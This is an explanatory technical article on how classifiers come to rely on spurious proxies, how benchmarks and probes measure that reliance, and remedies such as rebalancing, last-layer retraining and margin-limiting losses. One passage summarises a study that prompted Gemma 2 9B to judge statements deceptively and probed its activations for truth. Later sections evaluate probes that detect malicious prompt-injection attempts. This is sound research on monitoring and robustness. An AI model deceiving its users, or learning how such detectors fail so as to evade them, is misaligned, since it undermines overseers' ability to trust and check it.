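A proxy can remain useful on data from a new source. In the worked example, if the new source had 10% conflict cases instead of 5%, the proxy follower would have the highest accuracy at 90%, followed by the mixed classifier at 87.5% and the signal reader at 85%. This is the same order as in distribution, and it reverses only when conflict cases exceed 15%, the signal reader's error rate. A researcher who tested many such classifiers on the new source would find that those with higher accuracy before the shift also had higher accuracy after it, and might conclude that relying on the proxy was harmless.

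Colored digits show the same effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods stayed accurate on sets where the correlation between color and label was +90% or +80%, but did poorly where it was −90%.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks have this fault. "Accuracy on the line" means that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy after the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reliably test reliance on a proxy, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under those conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates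 the danger with a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment would not expose this shortcut.

The pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. Suppose two mixed classifiers each follow the proxy on half of their inputs, but one reads the signal correctly 75% of the time and the other 85%. They score 85% and 90% in distribution, and 62.5% and 67.5% when the proxy is randomised. Both lose 22.5 points under this severe shift, but the better classifier stays ahead. A positive correlation is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the shift was mild. A broken correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark tests reliance either, because *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that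 noisy data with nuisance features can also break the correlation.

An average can also hide a group of texts on which the ranking of models reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 text models on CivilComments and recorded which test comments each one labeled correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models left out of the search. One subset of 25,000 comments, about half of the test set, had a correlation of −0.3 or lower between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. On most of their data sets, the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method does more than collect hard or mislabeled cases.

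Reliance on a proxy could produce such a subset, but so could a difference in how readily models label a comment toxic, as in the earlier comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers. The second explanation is less likely for the study's chest X-rays, because the subset had almost the same class balance as the full test set.

The finding is also weaker than one summary suggests. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3. A correlation that weak does not imply that the best model overall is the worst on those subsets.

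### Four measures on one classifier

A hypothetical toxicity filter adds two numbers to get the log-odds that a comment is toxic. The first comes from the comment's wording. It always has the correct sign, and its size is 3 if the meaning is clear and 1 if it is borderline. The second comes from the proxy and is +2 if the comment names a social group and −2 if it doesn't. Half of the comments of each kind are clear, and 5% of the training comments are conflict cases.

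The filter gets every aligned case right. Among conflict cases, it gets the borderline comments wrong but the clear ones right, because 3 outweighs 2. Its in-distribution accuracy is 97.5%. The table compares the measures on all comments and on a test set with only clear ones. Coefficient retention is Fomin's measure of how much of a feature's weight remains when training leaves out one source. Here the training data come from several sources, and the proxy is equally predictive in each.

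| Measure | All comments | Clear comments only |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy when the proxy is randomised | 22.5 points | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Verdicts reversed by adding or removing a group name | 50% | 0% |
| Average change in the probability of "toxic" from the same edit | 47 points | 26 points |
| Coefficient retention of the proxy | About 1 | About 1 |

On clear comments, the filter appears to ignore the proxy by both accuracy measures, but the edit moves its probabilities by 26 points. The filter therefore relies on the proxy as reliance is defined here, although this reliance causes no errors on those comments. For a company that wants to know how the filter will treat borderline comments, the edit is more informative than the accuracy measures.

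Coefficient retention gives no sign of a shortcut in either column, because leaving out one source barely changes the proxy's weight. If the proxy had been predictive in only one source, its retention could be near zero in a filter with the same weights. Retention therefore measures how much a weight depends on one source, whereas the other measures describe what the finished classifier does. This may partly explain why deleting Fomin's low-retention features hardly changed performance on held-out data.

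*From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a stability measure for finished models. It measures how much a model's sensitivity to a feature varies between sources, relative to its average sensitivity, so it doesn't depend on the size of the feature's weight. In a linear model of the data, it identifies the proxies exactly if only they shift between sources. If the true signals shift too, it can wrongly flag them as proxies.

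Worst-group accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can be low without any reliance. Suppose that toxic comments that name no group are mostly sarcastic, and a different filter, which ignores group names, catches half of them. It too has a worst-group accuracy of 50%, but editing the names changes nothing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, correct for difficulty by comparing the classifier with a "clean" one that doesn't use the proxy:

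spuriousness score = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on conflict cases / clean classifier's accuracy on them)|.

The imagined filter scores 0.5 if a clean classifier gets every conflict case right, and the filter that does poorly on sarcasm scores 0 if a clean classifier does equally poorly. On artificial sentences whose length was the proxy, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with the change in output when a sentence was edited. The agreement is good, but it comes from a single simple task.

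To get the clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues train on examples that all have the same proxy value. If those examples were all comments that name a group, 95% of them would be toxic, assuming 5% proxy noise and equally common classes. Unless researchers rebalance such a training set, the clean classifier may do badly for reasons unrelated to the proxy.

### Why a probe doesn't show what a model uses

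If a probe can read the proxy from a model's activations, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately read properties that a model didn't need for its task.

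The probe may also read something other than the proxy. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the activations represent the proxy perfectly and separately from the signal. Suppose one number in the activations represents the signal and is always +1 or −1. A second number represents the proxy and is +1 or −1 in aligned cases and +2 or −2 in conflict cases. The sign of the second number always gives the proxy's value, so an ideal probe would give that number a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.

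A max-margin probe also uses the signal, because it keeps its squared weights as small as the margins allow. Weights of 2/3 on the proxy and 1/3 on the signal give every case a margin of 1, and their squares sum to 0.56, compared with 1 for the ideal probe. Training therefore produces the mixed probe, although it is no more accurate than the ideal one. The proof covers any data in which the signal also separates the cases closest to the ideal probe's boundary, which here are the aligned ones. If some conflict cases were equally close, the probe in this example would put no weight on the signal.

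This undermines a popular test of use, in which researchers remove from the activations whatever the probe reads and check whether the model performs worse. In the example, removing the probe's direction changes a signal of 1 to 0.4 in an aligned case and to 1.6 in a conflict case. In an aligned case with a proxy number of 3, the signal would become −0.4. A classifier that used only the signal would then misclassify that case, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the proxy.

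Kumar and colleagues found such errors in practice. They trained MultiNLI classifiers not to use negation, then repeatedly removed the directions that probes for negation found. Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with the label in the probes' training data.

Their result also weakens some earlier evidence about probes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this kind of removal and concluded that a probe's accuracy isn't correlated with a property's importance to the task. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control, but this doesn't rule out the error because random directions would seldom coincide with the signal. Singh's entanglement measure has a related problem. If the proxy and label are correlated in the probes' training data,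 the two probes may point in similar directions even when the model represents the features separately.

A more direct test is to change individual features and watch the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements deceptively and studied a probe that detects truth in its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

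Some of this difference is due to how the features were selected, because the probe-only set excluded the features the answer was most sensitive to. On statements not used for the ranking, the rates were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The low overlap between the rankings is better evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

### Informative features and invariant labels

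All these tests depend on researchers having correctly decided what counts as a proxy. Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict rule for language: any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always change the word's meaning. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that this rule combines. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label by itself. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature does not change the correct label.

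Suppose 90% of a site's comments about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. The word is a proxy in the usual sense, and it would mislead a classifier on a site whose users prefer sushi.

Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of four sentences: "It was great", "It was awful", "It wasn't great" and "It wasn't awful". Half of the sentences with "great" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word predicts the sentiment label by itself. But changing either one reverses the sentiment. A search for words correlated with the label would miss both, even though together they determine it.

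Such perfect balance is very rare in real text, so nearly every word is correlated with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are a threat. Correlations like the one with "pizza" are more likely to fail on text from a new source, because topic frequencies change between sources more easily than the meaning of "great" does.

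Neither property explains why researchers treat negation as a proxy in language inference. Adding "not" to a sentence often changes whether it contradicts another, just as changing an adjective does. MultiNLI's K may be negative partly because training a model to rely less on negation could also remove real evidence.

### Whether to remove a useful proxy

Removing a proxy can reduce accuracy wherever the correlation still holds. In the worked example, accuracy drops by ten points there. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that classifiers should keep such features and adjust their use in each new setting. It proves that, under certain conditions, predictions from stable features can guide this adjustment without correct labels from that setting.

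Suppose the correlation reverses, so that the proxy is right only 5% of the time. If errors in the signal and the proxy are independent, the proxy agrees with the signal reader's verdicts in

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5%

of cases. Someone who knows that the signal is right 85% of the time can work back from this figure to the proxy's 5%. A classifier that then does the opposite of what the proxy indicates is right 95% of the time, ten points better than the signal alone. But this requires knowing which features are stable, and having enough content from the new setting to measure the agreement. The calculation also fails if the same texts mislead both readings.

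Researchers also disagree about whether a proxy that stays useful everywhere is spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation that holds in aggregate isn't spurious. They reply that a correlation produced by historical bias, such as the one between gender and occupation, can persist in every data set and still harm the people it misrepresents. This reply is persuasive for toxicity filters, because when a filter uses the names of social groups to gain a little accuracy overall, the people who discuss those groups harmlessly bear most of the errors.

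Keeping a proxy is also hard to justify when someone can manipulate it. A forger who learns that a detector treats silence as a sign of real speech can add silence to a fake recording.

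## Whether training on decoupled data removes the reliance

Editing test examples can show that a trained classifier uses a proxy, but not how it came to use it. Retraining can test whether the correlation between the proxy and the label in the training data is a cause. If researchers break that correlation, change nothing else, and find that reliance on the proxy falls, then the correlation was one of the causes. If reliance doesn't fall, either the correlation didn't matter or the new training data didn't break it thoroughly enough.

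### Four hundred randomised examples among 40,000

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) ran this experiment on artificial data in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*. Each example is a point on a shape like a windmill. The blade it lies on determines the label exactly, but the blades are bent, so the boundary between the classes is complicated. The proxy is the point's distance from the center, which is much easier to read. The proxy matched the label in 39,600 of the 40,000 training examples. The researchers set it at random in the other 400, so it conflicted with the label in about 200 of them.

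A small network trained in the usual way labeled almost 100% of new examples correctly when the proxy matched the label, and 60% when the proxy was randomised. The proxy still matches the label in half of the randomised examples, so the network must have labeled only about 20% of the conflict cases, where the two disagree, correctly.

The researchers then replaced more of the ordinary examples with randomised ones, keeping the total at 40,000. The table shows accuracy on the randomised test. "Resampling" means that training used randomised and ordinary examples equally often, and the last column adds a penalty explained below.

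| Randomised share of training data | Usual training | Resampling | Resampling and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| 10% | 63% | 74% | 88% |
| 50% | 77% | 74% | 88% |

Accuracy under usual training rose as the correlation weakened, so the correlation was a cause of the reliance. But even with half of the training examples randomised, the network got only about 60% of conflict cases right. The remaining reliance probably comes from availability, because the signal is perfect here and the same kind of network did much better with the penalty.

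### Penalising dependence between representations

The network computes one set of numbers, or representation, for predicting the blade and another for predicting the distance. When the researchers randomise the distance, the two properties are independent, so the two representations should be too. Usual training doesn't ensure this, because it optimises for correct labels, and in 99% of the examples information about the distance helps to predict the blade.

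Sreekumar and Boddeti measured the dependence by calculating how similar each pair of examples is in each representation, then checking how closely the two sets of similarities match. The score is 0 for independent representations and 1 for a perfect match. With 400 randomised examples, the score was 0.79 after the usual training and 0.54 after resampling.

They then trained many networks of different sizes with resampling. The rank correlation between this score and the relative drop in accuracy was 0.81. Every network with a large drop had strongly dependent representations, but some with strong dependence had little or no drop. A low score is therefore evidence against a large drop, but a high score doesn't establish one, much as a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

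The penalty adds the dependence score to the training loss, but only for randomised examples, since the two properties are correlated in the others. A representation that contained no information would also avoid the penalty, so another term encourages each representation to depend on its own label. With 1% of the examples randomised, accuracy on conflict cases rose from about 46% with resampling alone to about 61% with the penalty.

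The gains on real data were much smaller. In celebrity portraits where gender was the proxy for smiling, the penalty raised accuracy on the randomised test by 1 to 2 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2 to 5. In online comments where mentions of women were the proxy for toxicity, it changed accuracy on the randomised test by less than a point and lowered in-distribution accuracy by up to 2 points. Sreekumar and Boddeti count the smaller gap between the two scores as greater robustness, but for the comments the gap shrank mostly because in-distribution accuracy fell.

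Results on medical images give some support for combining the two methods. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several such penalties on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. The best models combined a penalty with rebalanced training data and resisted shortcuts better than models trained with rebalancing alone.

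### Retraining only the last layer

A remedy that takes less compute is to refit only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data, much as Ye and colleagues did. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson described this method in 2023 as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR in the benchmark comparison above). It can work only if the earlier layers still contain a usable version of the signal.

Balancing the data normally requires people to mark the proxy in each example. For each pattern it has verified, *UNMASK* instead uses the program that detects the pattern to sort the training examples by label and by whether the pattern is present. It then takes equal numbers from each group and pools the selections for all the patterns.

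On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer this way raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. The published result with hand-labeled groups is 70.1%, so the automatic groups did at least as well.

The gain may not have come from breaking the link between group names and toxicity. As a comparison, the researchers built groups from the ten words most strongly associated with a label, all of them insults and none the name of a social group. Worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8% on average, although it varied widely between runs. Toxic comments make up half of the balanced data, so retraining probably makes the classifier more likely to label any comment toxic, which can raise worst-group accuracy by itself. Retraining on data balanced only by class would show how much of the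 gain this explains.

*UNMASK* also repeated its edits on retrained BERT models, which is a more direct test. Removing a pattern shifted the output about 60% less than before retraining, so retraining reduced the reliance but left a good part of it. The 60% figure may overstate the reduction, because a classifier that becomes less confident in general also shows smaller shifts.

In language inference, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. One proposed explanation is that the patterns there are spread across three labels in ways that a new last layer can't correct. A method that retrains the whole network did better. It first trains a small model whose only input is which patterns are present, then combines that model's predictions with the main network's during training, so learning the patterns again does little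 to reduce the main network's training loss. With extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label, this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. When the second sentence didn't follow from the first, the improved BERT still got only 19% to 55% of pairs right, depending on the type of pair.

The film reviews are a check, because BERT had shown no reliance on the patterns found there. Retraining on groups built from them left accuracy at about 92%. That result means little by itself, since removing a shortcut need not raise in-distribution accuracy. In more informative tests on other collections, accuracy rose by 1 point on one and fell by 1 and 4 points on two others, in a single training run.

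### Losses that limit the margin

The remedies so far require someone, or some program, to mark the proxy. Puli and colleagues designed four losses that don't. They follow from the max-margin theorem, in which the proxy wins because it produces large margins cheaply. The simplest adds a penalty on large outputs:

loss = log loss + λ × (output)².

With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the loss on an example falls until its margin reaches about 1.2 and then rises. A classifier that relies on the proxy tends to have larger margins on aligned cases than on conflict cases. The penalty increases the loss at those large margins, so the classifier can reach a lower loss by using a feature that gives every example about the same margin.

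The table compares this loss with usual training and with Just Train Twice, which trains one classifier and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Each cell gives two worst-group accuracies. For the first, the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using validation examples with the proxy marked. For the second, they used only the validation examples' class labels.

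| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

All four losses beat standard training on every data set, with or without marks, although each figure averages only two runs. Just Train Twice is supposed to work without knowledge of the proxy, but it did worse than standard training on two of the three data sets when the researchers had no marks to help them choose settings.

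### Remedies that failed on held-out data sets

Fomin had much less success with malicious prompts. Fomin tried seven remedies to improve probes on data sets left out of training, and none changed average accuracy on those sets by as much as 2 points.

| Remedy | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing 16 directions that identify the data set | −1.75 points |
| Weighting data sets to count equally | −1.0 |
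| Balancing categories of attack | −0.8 |
| A milder version of equal weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the classes | −0.1 to 0 |
| Adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Deleting features that depend on one data set (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Accuracy changed much more on some individual data sets than it did on average. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on a set of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the chosen directions carried information that the probe used. They contained 9.2% of the length of the probe's direction, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin concludes that the signals for data set and for malice partly overlap.

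Most of the data sets contain a single class, so information about the data set inevitably overlaps with information about the class. In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to identify the data set from the network's representation, and the network is trained to make it fail. If this worked perfectly, prompts from an all-malicious set and an all-harmless set would have the same distribution of representations, and any detector using them would be useless because it would flag the same share of both.

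Weighting can reduce Mosscap's influence on training, but it can't add harmless prompts in Mosscap's format, so the training data would still contain no conflict cases for that format. Balancing the classes couldn't do much either, because 47% of the prompts were already malicious.

The presence of conflict cases seems to matter more to whether a remedy works than whether the researchers knew the proxy. Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and the windmill data all have some. Where there are none, information about which feature to use has to come from elsewhere, such as a prompt in which developers name the feature. Knowing the proxy doesn't explain which remedies worked. Fomin knew the source of every prompt, while Puli and colleagues did not have the proxy marked in their training data.

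The tests also differed. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments reflects reliance on one known proxy in text similar to the training data. The gap on new collections of prompts may also have causes other than shortcuts, so a remedy that removed every shortcut might not close it. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so better settings may exist.

### The cost in accuracy

Giving up a proxy lowers in-distribution accuracy when the true signal is noisy. Sreekumar and Boddeti show this with a linear model that predicts a number from two noisy readings, one of the signal and one of the proxy. The weight that training gives the proxy contains the factor

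(1 − β) × (variance of the signal's noise),

where β is the randomised share of the training data. It is zero only if the signal has no noise or every example is randomised.

Suppose the number has a variance of 1, and so does the noise in each reading. Without randomised data, the best predictor gives each reading a weight of 1/3 and has a mean squared error of 0.33. A predictor that uses only the signal has an error of 0.50. When the proxy is randomised, the error of the predictor that uses both readings rises to 0.78, while the signal-only predictor's error stays at 0.50.

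The same reasoning shows why a few decoupled examples may achieve nothing when the signal is noisy. In the worked example, randomising 1% of the training data raises the proxy noise only from 5% to 5.45%. The best predictor switches to the signal when the proxy noise reaches 15%, which requires the randomised share, or the weight that training gives it, to exceed 22%.

The remedy may lower in-distribution accuracy even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. On the windmill data, accuracy fell from almost 100% with usual training to about 96% with resampling and the penalty, presumably because the network never fully learned to recognize the bent blades.

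### Choosing a remedy and testing it

If researchers try several remedies and keep the one that scores best on a decoupled split, that score is no longer a fair test of the remedy, because it is partly luck. The group that determines worst-group accuracy in *UNMASK*'s language-inference test has only 87 examples, so a classifier that is right 75% of the time on such examples would typically score within about 5 points of 75%. If ten remedies were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would be about 7 points too high on average.

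Testing on fresh examples with the same proxy removes the effect of luck, but it still covers only the proxy that guided the choice. In Puli and colleagues' results for CelebA, using the marks only to choose settings and decide when to stop raised the worst-group accuracy of usual training from 57.5% to 72.8%. The higher figure is a fair estimate for a developer who has marked the proxy, but far too optimistic for one who hasn't or whose classifier relies on a different proxy.

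Fomin chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to use by the probes' accuracy on the held-out data sets, so those scores are probably a little high. For Llama, held-out accuracy ranged from 72% to 82% across seven combinations of layer and position in the prompt. It would be safer to choose the layer using some of the held-out data sets and report accuracy on the others.
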